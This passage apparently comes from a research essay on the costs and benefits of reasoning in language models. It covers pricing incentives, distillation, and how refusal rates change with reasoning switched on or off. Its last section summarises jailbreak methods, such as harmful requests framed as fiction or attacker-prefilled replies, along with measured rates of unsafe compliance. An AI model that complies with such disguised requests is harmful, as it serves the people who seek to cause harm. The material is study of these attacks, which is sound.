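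This moved the best choice even further toward small models trained for a long time. On a set of simple reasoning questions, a model with 37 million weights and enough compute for 27 tries succeeded on 57.9 percent. A model with 901 million weights, which took as much compute to train but had enough for only one try, succeeded on 18.4 percent. After further training on particular tasks, the small models still did better, although the best choice moved part of the way back toward larger models trained for less time. All the models had fewer than a billion weights, so the result may not carry over exactly to commercial systems.

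Roberts and colleagues also counted a question as solved if any try was right. A user who gets a single reply benefits only if something can pick out the right try, such as a test suite for code or a checker for proofs. When such a check exists, pressure to save money can lead developers to use a small network and a lot of run-time search. The tries can run in parallel, so they add much less delay than generating an equal number of reasoning tokens in sequence. Without a check, the extra tries are less useful, and the developer must again choose a model based on its first answer.

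### When further reasoning is worth its cost

For a single request, the decision is whether to keep reasoning or answer now. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general rule in 1991, which *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies to AI agents that operate software: a computation is worth doing if its expected contribution to the decision justifies its cost. As a formula, the net value of further reasoning is

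(expected value of the action chosen after reasoning) − (expected value of the action chosen now) − (cost in money and delay)

In *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, which summarizes part of Russell and Wefald's book, Liu (1999) notes that computation isn't worthwhile when the time it takes outweighs the gain or when it can't make any difference.

Suppose an immediate answer is right 90 percent of the time, and 3,000 reasoning tokens would raise that to 98 percent. The tokens cost 2 cents, and the 30-second wait costs the user 30 cents if their time is worth $36 an hour. Reasoning then costs 32 cents per answer and prevents eight errors in every hundred answers, so it pays if an error costs more than $4. If the job runs overnight with nobody waiting, it pays if an error costs more than 25 cents.

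Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, did this calculation with measured costs and error rates. They added the price of an answer, its delay multiplied by a price of delay, and its chance of error multiplied by a price of error. On 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems, the three reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as three other models and took up to 10 times as long, but made far fewer errors. When delay was assigned no cost, the reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than 20 cents (the paper's abstract gives one cent). This threshold was generally about $10 when a minute of delay cost up to $5, and $100 when a minute cost $10.

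They advised using the most powerful model for meaningful human work, since errors usually cost more than computation. They excluded web services where a tenth of a second matters, and the models date from 2025. The figures still show how much the value of reasoning depends on whether someone is waiting for the answer.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. With the illustrative prices above, a 0.1-cent answer that is right 90 percent of the time costs 0.11 cents per success, against about 2 cents for one that is right 98 percent of the time. The cheap model's cost per success is much lower because the basic measure counts the price of another attempt as the only cost of a failure. Users can add losses from failures and the value of time, which could reverse the ranking.

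Animals face a similar choice. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, modeled an animal with a fast habit system, which stores an estimated value for each action, and a slow planning system, which works out the consequences. The animal plans only when

value of perfect information > average reward rate × planning time

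The left side is the animal's expected gain from learning an action's exact value, which is large when the stored estimates are uncertain and close together. The right side is the reward it gives up while planning. An animal that usually finds two pieces of food a minute gives up 0.2 pieces by planning for six seconds. Similarly, when a provider's chips are fully used, reasoning for one user displaces other users' requests, so the cost of that reasoning includes what those requests would have earned.

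Practice makes the stored estimates more certain, so the animal plans less. This is usually sensible, but it can fail if the world changes. In the experiments that the model explains, rats learned to perform an action for food, and experimenters then made the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training responded to the change, while those with extensive training went on performing the action. In the model, the habit system alone estimates the value of planning, and its stored values haven't changed. It therefore registers little need to plan just when planning would help most. (The rats resemble the habitual saver more than the miser, since the experiment doesn't show that they value the action for itself.)

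People also fall back on habits under time pressure. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment in which volunteers learned to press one of four keys for each of four signals. One group practiced for 4,000 trials and the other for about 40. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the signals. When they had to respond quickly, people with long practice pressed the old keys more often than the others. With more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the groups did not differ, because people had enough time to override the habit.

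### Who pays for the reasoning and who bears the error

Russell and Wefald's rule weighs gains against costs as though both fell on the same person. In an AI service, the provider pays for the computation, while the user waits for the answer and bears the harm if it is wrong. The table splits the costs in the earlier example between the provider and the user. Under per-token pricing, the provider charges 2.5 cents for tokens that cost it 2 cents.

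| Effect of 3,000 reasoning tokens, in cents | An error costs $5 | An error costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| User's gain from fewer errors | +40 | +8 |
| User's loss from waiting | −30 | −30 |
| User's net result, flat subscription | +10 | −22 |
| Provider's net result, flat subscription | −2 | −2 |
| User's net result, per-token price | +7.5 | −24.5 |
| Provider's net result, per-token price | +0.5 | +0.5 |

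When an error costs the user $5, the user would want the reasoning, but a provider charging a flat subscription saves money by skipping it. Under per-token pricing, the provider makes money on reasoning even when an error costs $1 and the user would be better off without it. These figures leave out the risk of losing customers to a competitor, which gives a provider some reason to care about errors. An effort setting also lets customers make part of the decision themselves.

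Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, studied a contractor that answers requests with publicly available models and receives a share α of the value of the result. They assumed that quality rises with the number of tokens x as m × (1 − e^(−kx)), where m is the highest quality the model can reach and k determines how quickly it gets there. If c is the cost of a token relative to the value of the task, the contractor does best with

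x* = (1/k) × ln(α × m × k / c)

Suppose a right answer is worth $1, m is 90 percent, k is 0.001 and a token costs a thousandth of a cent. A contractor that received the whole value would use about 4,500 tokens and be right 89 percent of the time. With half the value, it would use about 3,800 and be right 88 percent of the time. With a tenth, it would use about 2,200 and be right 80 percent of the time. Below a share of about 1.1 percent, it wouldn't reason at all. Because of diminishing returns, the first cuts in reasoning reduce accuracy much less than later ones.

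The contractor also chooses which model to use. In Sreenivas and Larson's analysis, a low share can make a weaker, cheaper model more profitable, and a higher share can lead the contractor to switch to the stronger one. But in some cases the stronger model gives enough quality per dollar to be the better choice at every share.

In *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, Mahmood (2026) analyzed a provider that sends requests to either a standard or a reasoning model. The provider minimizes its costs, while the user weighs usefulness against delay and can ask again or give up. Their interests diverge when the model that is better for the user costs the provider more. Under some conditions, the provider can lower its costs by deliberately slowing its models down, which leaves the user worse off.

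Users may not find out that they are getting less than they paid for. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) points out that users can't see which model produced an answer, which gives providers an incentive to substitute a cheaper one. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) note in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that outputs vary randomly anyway, so a few poor answers prove little. Both papers propose tying payment to measured quality. The incentive they describe is not evidence that any particular provider acts on it.

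*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite incentive. In its example, a provider can answer with 70 percent accuracy at a cost of 25 cents or with 90 percent accuracy at a cost of $1, and it charges 25 percent above cost. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, so the extra 20 points are worth 40 cents but add 75 cents to the provider's cost. The provider still prefers the expensive mode because its profit rises from about 6 cents to 25 cents, and the user stays because the only competitor offers even less value.

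Artola Velasco and colleagues also simulated markets using measured accuracy and token counts from small open models. In a market of nine models without built-in reasoning, competition led to 16 tries per question, while an auction designed to remove the incentive for extra tries led to 2. The highest possible combined benefit to users and providers was 19 percent above what the market produced. With three reasoning models, the difference was about 0.6 percent. The simulations assumed that all users value accuracy equally and choose only on quality and price. They show that whether providers are pushed toward more or less computation depends on how they charge, so high computing costs alone don't imply that users get too little reasoning.

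### Efficient savings and excessive reliance

Models can skip some reasoning without any loss. *Settle* (2026) describes models that keep checking and restating an answer that no longer changes. Its method prompts the model for a short answer at successive points in the reasoning, finds where the answer becomes stable, and trains the model to stop there. In a test on mathematics problems, a small model trained this way scored about 7 percentage points higher than the original model with a cap of 4,096 tokens, while using about 7 percent fewer tokens. Savings of the same size can therefore be harmless or damaging, depending on which requests they affect.

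*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) multiplies the value of stopping by a number γ, less than 1, for each further stretch of reasoning. Continuing is worthwhile only if each stretch raises the chance of choosing the same action as full reasoning would by a factor of at least 1/γ. With γ at 0.95, a chance of 80 percent would have to rise to at least 84.2 percent. Because the method measures agreement with full reasoning, it rewards reaching a bad action sooner if full reasoning would lead to that same action. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) stops reasoning when the model is confident or the problem looks unsolvable, with thresholds chosen to keep errors within a rate the user will accept.

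It can also make sense to skip reasoning that would have changed the answer, if the improvement is worth less than the cost. A provider relies too much on a fast policy when more reasoning would have been worth its full cost, counting losses that the provider doesn't bear. These losses are easy to leave out. Zellinger and Thomson estimate from malpractice payments that an error in medical diagnosis costs about $333, but by their figures only one error in about 1,500 leads to a lawsuit. The estimate may be right for a hospital's budget, but it omits most of the harm to patients.

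Rare failures are also easy to miss in an average. Suppose that once in a thousand requests, a distilled model makes an error that the large model would have avoided, and each error costs someone $1. At a billion requests a day, the errors cost $1 million a day and the small model saves $19 million. Replacing the large model is efficient on average, even if all million errors come from one cached disposition in situations where it no longer serves its purpose.

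The service could do even better by sending only those requests to the large model, which would cost $20,000 a day, but it would have to recognize them. Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes a request on if it is unsure. When they ignored delay, using the large model alone was generally better than a cascade once an error cost more than 10 cents. The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which was worse at the problems than a smaller Llama model but much better at judging whether its own answers were right. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, though the researchers thought this had little effect. In the example of a billion requests, a system that caught every error by passing on 5 percent of requests would spend $1 million on the large model, as much as the errors cost. If it had to pass on more, leaving the errors in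 place would be cheaper.

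## Experiments on training models to answer with less reasoning

Whether a distilled model saves money overall depends on how many more errors it makes than the model it replaces. Researchers have measured the increase in errors by training models to answer with little or no reasoning and comparing them with versions that reason at length. The results are also relevant to the claim that a system relies more on cached dispositions when it reasons less. A quick answer may be a stored conclusion, or the model may have worked it out within its forward passes.

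### Four ways to cut run-time reasoning

To distill reasoning into direct answers, a developer has a model solve many problems with long reasoning. The developer keeps the answers that look reliable, deletes the reasoning, and trains the same model or a smaller one to produce each answer from the question alone. A less drastic version condenses the reasoning instead of deleting it, so the trained model still reasons, but briefly.

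Reinforcement learning needs no examples of short answers, because it strengthens whichever of the model's own attempts score well. To favor short ones, the developer can put a price λ on every token:

reward = (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) − λ × (number of tokens)

Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time after 3,000 reasoning tokens and 60 percent of the time when it answers at once. With a penalty λ of 0.0001 per reasoning token, the average reward is 0.65 with reasoning and about 0.60 without it, so training favors reasoning. If the developer doubles λ, the average reward with reasoning falls to 0.35, and training favors the direct answer even though it is wrong eight times as often.

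A token budget penalizes long responses more abruptly. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, describes how the Chinese company Moonshot trained its model Kimi K3. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, but a response that exceeded its token budget earned −1. A wrong guess within the budget therefore scored better than a right answer that ran over. If reasoning has a one-in-three chance of running over and is otherwise right 95 percent of the time, it earns 0.30 on average, while a guess within the budget that is right 40 percent of the time earns 0.40.

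Moonshot reported that training with a fixed token budget may make a model so used to short solutions that it no longer benefits from longer ones. For Kimi K2.5, the company therefore alternated between training phases with and without a budget, and applied the budget to a problem only once the model solved it often enough. In a test on an earlier Kimi model, this method cut token use by 25 to 30 percent with little change in benchmark scores.

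A developer can train one model for several effort settings by writing the setting into the prompt and varying the penalty per token to match. Thinking Machines Lab did this for its model Inkling, whose effort setting is a number between 0 and 1. For Kimi K3, Moonshot instead trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three effort levels and three fields, and distilled them into a single model. When a user selects low effort, K3 therefore draws on behavior the specialists learned under a low token budget.

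Serving software can cut a model's reasoning short without changing the model's weights. The software counts the reasoning tokens, closes the reasoning section when they reach a limit, and has the model answer from what it has written so far. Alibaba's Qwen3 could continue after being interrupted this way even though its developers had not trained it to.

Distillation, length penalties and effort training change a model's weights, so they can create cached dispositions, while an imposed stop only cuts the reasoning short. Developers sometimes combine training with an imposed stop. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on reasoning cut off at random points and followed by the original answers, so the model learned how to respond to a stop. Reasoning can also be turned off in many models by starting the reply with an empty reasoning section. Qwen3's developers trained it on examples in that format,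 so the empty section triggers a behavior the model learned in training.

### Early experiments in chess and language

Chess is a convenient test of distillation because a search program can supply as many answers that take a lot of computation as researchers want. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The 15.3 billion estimates, at 50 milliseconds each, took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one machine. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the estimates. During a game, the network scores each legal move in one forward pass, and the software plays the highest-scoring move without explicitly looking ahead to the opponent's reply.

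The network reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91 percent of the available game points. The network also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions had occurred in its training data, so it could not have memorized most of the solutions.

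The network did less well against other programs. In a tournament, it was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data was rated 2711. With that gap, the network would be expected to score about 9 percent of the points in a match between the two. In the same tournament, search added hundreds of rating points to programs whose weights stayed fixed. DeepMind's AlphaZero was rated 1777 when it played the move its network ranked highest and 2470 when it also ran 400 simulations before each move. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, the two ratings were 2292 and 2858.

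Some of the network's failures came from information missing from its training data. Its input described the current position but almost none of the earlier moves, so it couldn't detect when it was about to repeat a position for the third time, which ends the game in a draw. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning. The training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100 percent, however many moves it took. Several moves could therefore look equally good, and the network could switch between winning plans without completing any of them, which sometimes risked a draw or even a loss. To address this, the researchers consulted Stockfish whenever the five best moves all scored above 99 percent, which reintroduced search in positions where the stored values were no longer useful.

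The chess network resembles the agent in Marklund and colleagues' example, which stays in a valuable state and never goes on to the goal. But the network failed because its training data was coarse, not because it had a separate preference for promising positions. A system can therefore appear to value a means as an end when it only lacks the information to choose the next step.

Language models are harder to distill in this way because no program can reliably answer every question. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) took the terms in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thought and System 2 is slow and deliberate. For tasks with a single answer, they applied a slow method to each question several times and kept the question only if the answers were consistent enough, so nobody had to supply correct answers. They then trained the model to give the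 consistent answer without the intermediate steps.

The team tried four slow methods on five tasks. Distillation successfully taught models to ignore biased opinions and irrelevant details in a prompt, to grade other models' answers, and to do some reasoning tasks in which the slow method first rephrased the question. The distilled model sometimes did better than the slow method it had learned from. Distillation failed for complex mathematics that needed step-by-step reasoning. This may be because a model can store advice that is the same every time, such as "ignore the opinion in the prompt", whereas the steps of a mathematics problem depend on its numbers.

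### How much accuracy survives

Later experiments found a similar division. *PaceReasoner* (Jia, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a model's long answers to improve its short ones. The model wrote 15 responses to each question, choosing each time whether to reason first. Training rewarded answers that matched the majority, and gradually gave more weight to the majority among the long responses. Short responses also earned a bonus, which became a penalty if they outnumbered the long ones. As in Yu and colleagues' work, training did not use known correct answers.

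These results are for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about 4 billion weights. The token counts are averages and cover only the text before the answer.

| Test | After training, with reasoning | After training, short mode | Before training, short mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 80.8% (92 tokens) | 80.2% (12 tokens) | 25.8% (482 tokens) |
| Graduate-level science | 36.9% (168 tokens) | 36.9% (51 tokens) | 11.6% (306 tokens) |
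| Competition-style mathematics | 77.2% (450 tokens) | 39.8% (15 tokens) | 31.6% (401 tokens) |
| School mathematics | 93.7% (174 tokens) | 39.1% (19 tokens) | 30.9% (286 tokens) |

The short mode kept nearly all of the long mode's accuracy on the two multiple-choice tests but lost about half of it or more in mathematics. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights showed the same pattern. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell even further on the school problems, from 89.6 percent with reasoning to 15.5 percent without it.

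Some of the improvement had little to do with distilled reasoning. The science test offers four choices per question, so guessing would earn 25 percent, and the untrained short mode scored less than half that. Training must have partly taught the model to give a usable answer. But on the school problems, the content of the long answers mattered. When Jia and colleagues dropped the bonus for agreeing with the long answers, the short mode scored 25.8 percent instead of 39.1. On the competition-style problems, dropping the bonus made almost no difference.

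The researchers trained on the same questions they later used for testing, so the table doesn't show how the method handles unfamiliar problems. Two further tests do. After training on everyday knowledge, the short mode scored 34.7 percent in science, close to the 36.9 percent it reached after training on the science questions. After training on school problems, it scored 36.8 percent on the competition-style ones, compared with 39.8 percent after training on those problems and 31.6 percent without training. The gain carried over in both cases, though in mathematics even direct training added only 8.2 percentage points.

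A developer can also store lessons in the prompt. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Reason Wide, Not Deep* that AI agents often reason their way to the same procedure on every task. A customer service agent, for example, repeatedly has to work out that it shouldn't look up an account until the customer has given an email address. The Microsoft team collected records of 35 to 50 training tasks in each of four fields. A coding agent analyzed the records and wrote a "skill", a list of rules 40 to 130 lines long. The team then added the skill to the prompt of a model with its reasoning switched off.

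The test tasks were new but came from the same fields. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the success rates and the average output per task were:

| Field | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks | 71.3% (3,723 tokens) | 56.7% (952 tokens) | 78.7% (832 tokens) |
| Spreadsheets | 61.3% (3,291 tokens) | 44.7% (960 tokens) | 56.0% (831 tokens) |
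| Telecom support | 45.0% (2,143 tokens) | 19.2% (421 tokens) | 33.3% (597 tokens) |
| Retail support | 35.0% (1,615 tokens) | 32.5% (536 tokens) | 40.8% (565 tokens) |

The skill recovered 55 percent of the gap between reasoning and no reasoning in telecom support and 68 percent in spreadsheets. In the other two fields, scores were higher with the skill than with reasoning, but the original gap in retail was only 2.5 points, or one task out of 40.

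One household task was to put a cool tomato in a microwave. Without the skill, the model put the tomato in without cooling it, then entered the command "look" twenty times in a row until it ran out of steps. The skill contained a rule that an adjective such as "cool" calls for an action. With that rule, the model cooled the tomato and finished the task. A rule like this applies to many tasks, so the model doesn't have to work it out each time. Telecom problems depend more on what a particular customer has just done, and spreadsheet problems depend more on the logic of the individual spreadsheet. Singh and colleagues concluded that these problems still require reasoning about the individual case.

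A skill cost between $1.28 and $2.44 to produce. In telecom, using one saved 1,546 output tokens per task compared with reasoning. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, it would pay for itself after about 320 tasks, ignoring the small cost of reading the longer prompt. Even a small business could therefore break even on this kind of precomputation.

The results for Qwen3.6-27B were less consistent. Reasoning made this model worse at household tasks and spreadsheets, while a skill raised its score on the household tasks from 82.7 to 98.0 percent. In retail, a skill lowered its score from 60.0 to 55.8 percent, perhaps because the rules constrained a model that could already do the tasks without them. Since a skill is plain text outside the weights, a developer can find and delete a harmful rule much more easily than a tendency in the weights.

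In *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested transfer to other subjects more widely. They placed an empty reasoning section before each answer and trained the model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, but they capped the answer's length, tightly at first and then more loosely.

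They tested a model with 1.5 billion weights on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school math competition. Training raised its accuracy with the empty section from 12.4 to 37.5 percent, and the trained model used an average of 5,300 tokens per response. Before training, the model scored 29.6 percent with full reasoning, using 16,700 tokens. On graduate-level science questions, which the training did not cover, accuracy with the empty section rose from 4.2 to 35.6 percent. The original model scored 16.3 percent on these questions with full reasoning. Both of its science scores are below the level of guessing, so here too the model must partly have learned to finish with a usable answer.

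Xu and colleagues compared this method with four other reinforcement-learning methods for shortening reasoning, all starting from the same small model. Before this training, the model averaged 19.4 percent accuracy over four tests, with 14,300 tokens per response. The four other methods used 22 to 55 percent fewer tokens and averaged between 18.9 and 21.5 percent. The new method averaged 28.5 percent with 4,400 tokens. Much of the model's original reasoning was evidently unnecessary, since several quite different methods removed a large part of it with little or no loss of accuracy.

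Training with the empty section also improved the same models when they reasoned at full length. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, trained this way only on mathematics, rose from 54.9 to 57.0 percent in programming and from 64.9 to 70.2 percent in following instructions. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation left its average over all tests almost unchanged. But training with the normal reasoning section and a 4,000-token cap on the whole response reduced accuracy in competition mathematics by more than 40 percent. A tight limit during training can thus do serious damage if it cuts off a long chain of reasoning, but an equally tight limit can be harmless or even useful when the model answers in a shorter style.

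A cascade can recover some of the lost accuracy if it can identify which fast answers are doubtful. In *When to Think Deeply*, He and Feng (2026) trained a controller to use a question, a small model's quick answer and signs of that model's confidence to detect doubtful answers and send those questions to a slower reasoning model. The controller sent 8.2 percent of 5,000 mathematics problems to the slower model, which raised accuracy from 47.9 to 48.9 percent. When the same number of problems were chosen at random, accuracy fell to 46.8 percent.

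The controller passed 410 problems to the slow model, which corrected about 111 of them. The net gain was only 51, so the slow model must also have changed about 60 right answers to wrong ones. More reasoning doesn't reliably override a bad first answer, and this controller recognized bad answers only slightly better than a simple measure of the fast model's confidence, which reached 48.2 percent.

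### Models that reason in the visible answer

The "thinking-free" responses in Xu and colleagues' experiment still ran to thousands of tokens. The reasoning section was empty, but the model reasoned in the answer instead, and it spent a growing share of its steps checking its work as training went on and the caps loosened.

Other models do the same. *HyperThink* (2026) notes that a response in non-thinking mode can still contain a full step-by-step solution. In *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, Marie (2026) examined models labeled "Instruct", which usually means that they reply directly. One of these, a later 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME problems than the first Qwen3 did with thinking turned off. It did so by writing thousands of tokens of hesitation, self-questioning and partial attempts before the answer. Marie found similar behavior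 in several other Instruct models, though the amount they wrote varied widely.

Telling a model not to reason doesn't always stop it from doing so. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told two versions of a Qwen3 model to solve school mathematics problems without reasoning. The Instruct version wrote 24 tokens on average, while the version trained for reasoning wrote 575. A survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes models that resume reasoning after the software has closed the reasoning section, sometimes without any marker to show that they have resumed.

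Training can better separate the thinking and non-thinking modes. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports a recipe that uses more data, takes its thinking and non-thinking examples from different questions, and teaches reasoning before mixing the two kinds of examples. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the average non-thinking response fell from 1,085 tokens with ordinary training to 585 with the recipe, with no loss of accuracy. Uses of words typical of reasoning, such as "wait", fell from 5,917 to 522. However, a 585-token response is still easily long enough for the model to work out a solution.

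"Thinking" and "non-thinking" modes may therefore differ in how much the model reasons, or only in where it writes the reasoning. Even if the two modes perform equally well, training may not have moved the work into the weights. The safest measure is the total text a model writes before it commits to an answer. By that measure, the trained short mode in *PaceReasoner* is a fast policy, since it usually wrote 10 to 50 tokens. GPT-5.4-mini with a skill is also a fast policy in the household tasks, where it averaged 832 tokens over about 22 turns, or 38 per turn, including the commands. The models in Xu and colleagues' experiment are better described as concise reasoners.

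### What a single forward pass can compute

A model that writes nothing before its answer may still do some calculation rather than only recall the answer. In a forward pass, the input goes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build on the results of the one before. Ruoss and colleagues tested how much depth matters in chess by training networks of equal size with different numbers of layers. A network with two layers solved 54.7 percent of the puzzles, and one with sixteen solved 81.3 percent. Four layers did worse than two, and going beyond sixteen didn't help, but the deeper networks' advantage suggests that they use the extra layers to calculate.

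The fixed depth also limits which problems a model can solve without reasoning tokens. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process all the input tokens in parallel. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) explains that a transformer that must answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle however long the input. Such a transformer can't, for example, work out the result of an arbitrarily long series of rearrangements, each applied to the result of the one before. Reasoning tokens remove this limit because the network can read its own intermediate results and continue from them.

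Models can do much useful work without writing out their reasoning. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems with no reasoning text. He measured difficulty by how long a problem would take a typical AIME contestant, and estimated the time at which a model's success rate fell to 50 percent. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, this was 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling about every nine months across successive models. If that trend has continued, models a year newer would manage about nine minutes. The human times are rough because Opus 4.5 itself estimated them.

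A related post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, reports that adding meaningless filler to the end of a prompt, such as a row of numbers, can improve a model's immediate answers. With filler, Opus 4.5 solved 51 percent of a set of fairly easy competition problems, up from 45 percent without it. Models from before 2024 gained nothing from filler. The filler contains no reasoning, but the network does some computation at every token, and later tokens can use the results. This lets the model do more computation in parallel, but not a longer chain of steps.

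These results are evidence against a simple link between less reasoning and more reliance on cached dispositions. Even if a developer removed all of a capable model's reasoning text, the model could still work out a fresh answer to a problem that takes a person several minutes. The results don't show that it does so in ordinary use, where it can answer a routine email acceptably from a cached disposition, without the calculation that a mathematics problem requires. Because the work inside a forward pass leaves no text, a user can't tell from the answer whether the model worked it out or relied on a cached disposition.

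### Stored conclusions or compressed computation

A distilled model might memorize its teacher's answers, learn a rule that covers many of them, or learn a shorter calculation that reaches them. The chess network did more than memorize, because it played well in positions it had never seen. Ruoss and colleagues regard it as an approximation of Stockfish's algorithm, but it may work without searching, by using learned patterns that usually predict what a search would find. That would fit a chess master's observation that the network occasionally makes tactical mistakes.

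*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a more recent example, Leela's BT4 network, which plays at grandmaster level with one forward pass per move. It learned from games that a search program played against itself, so its weights hold the results of an enormous amount of earlier search. Both networks had millions of games to learn from and rules that never change, advantages that a developer distilling a general assistant lacks.

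In the successful cases from Yu and colleagues, the student seems to have learned something closer to a rule. The slow method for dealing with biased opinions checks each prompt for material to leave out. After distillation, the model ignores such material without that separate step. This cached disposition is helpful as long as the material is irrelevant. But a customer's opinion, which may be a distraction in a factual question, may be the main point of a complaint. The slow method can detect the difference each time, while the distilled model will detect it only if its training covered such cases.

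The experiments on mathematics show the limits of compressing reasoning. After training, the short mode in *PaceReasoner* solved 39 percent of the school problems, so it had learned to do some calculation without writing out the steps, or at least to estimate well. The other problems that the long mode could solve apparently required written intermediate results. A provider that served only the short mode would save nearly 90 percent of the reasoning tokens on these problems but get most of the answers wrong. These errors are failures of calculation and provide little evidence about the model's habits or aims.

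When a stored conclusion and a compressed calculation would both give the right answer, accuracy on ordinary problems can't show which one a model used. A test would have to change the task so that the stored conclusion no longer applies, as the experimenters did with the rats' food. None of the model-training experiments did this systematically, and none examined what the trained models value.

Yu and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both used agreement among a model's own answers as a substitute for correctness, which risks rewarding errors. *PaceReasoner* gives less weight to a narrow majority among the long responses, but it can't detect an error that most of them share. The short mode then earns reward for repeating that error, and its answer contains no reasoning that a user could check for the faulty step.

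## Experiments comparing a model's values and safety at different reasoning budgets

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so refusal is convenient to study at different reasoning budgets. Attackers try to get around it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request as, for example, a scene in a novel. In experiments that vary the reasoning budget but keep the model the same, more reasoning sometimes makes the model safer but often doesn't. This suggests that lack of time to think isn't the main reason models act badly.

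### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Alibaba's Qwen3 models suit this comparison because users can switch their reasoning on or off without changing the weights. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports how often four of them responded unsafely on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents:

| Model | HarmBench, reasoning off | HarmBench, reasoning on | AgentHarm, reasoning off | AgentHarm, reasoning on |
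|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.5% | 22.6% | 25.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 19.0% | 23.1% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 30.2% | 13.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.5% | 15.3% | 17.3% | 21.2% |

Two papers found that reasoning made Qwen3 models less safe, while a third found that the effect varied with model size. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful prompts, and all three did worse with reasoning on. The rate of harmful answers rose from 35.4 to 41.4 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 30.9 to 41.5 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-8B's safety score on prompts about deception by 0.19. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but the smallest and largest ones riskier.

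Part of the increase may come from skill. A model that has worked through a harmful request can give more usable instructions, which a judge is more likely to count as harmful. Reasoning may also let a model justify complying, as *When Models Outthink Their Safety* suggests. In that case, the refusal was a disposition cached during training, and the model behaved worse because reasoning overrode it.

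Reasoning helped more consistently against attacks in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful reply and has the model continue it. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared fast and slow modes in ten models. One of them, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, complied with 35.2 percent of the attacks in fast mode and none in slow mode. A fast model tends to continue the text it is given, which is the kind of cached disposition that more reasoning ought to correct.

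A model may decide how to respond before it reasons. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that whether a model will refuse or comply is already largely predictable at the start of its reasoning, and that passages that look like deliberation about safety have little influence on the outcome. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that when three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judged the reliability of sources, they responded to how methodical a source sounded but failed to notice impossible statistics. Turning reasoning on did not correct this. In both settings, each model's score for sources with impossible figures stayed within 0.03 of its score for sources with valid ones.

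A model may still reason in its answer when its reasoning mode is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports that on hard math problems, Qwen3-8B averages 4,062 tokens in non-thinking mode and 11,394 in thinking mode.

### Shorter budgets and coarser weights

Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, varied the budget in finer steps. They started with L1, a small model that other researchers had trained to reason for a requested number of tokens. Its training covered only mathematics and science, and it did poorly on safety. They trained it further with reinforcement learning on safety prompts, each ending with an instruction to think for a given number of tokens between 0 and 4,000. The reward combined a safety score from Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, with a penalty for missing the requested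 length. They then tested versions with 1.5 billion and 8 billion weights on 60 jailbreaks, at 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 reasoning tokens.

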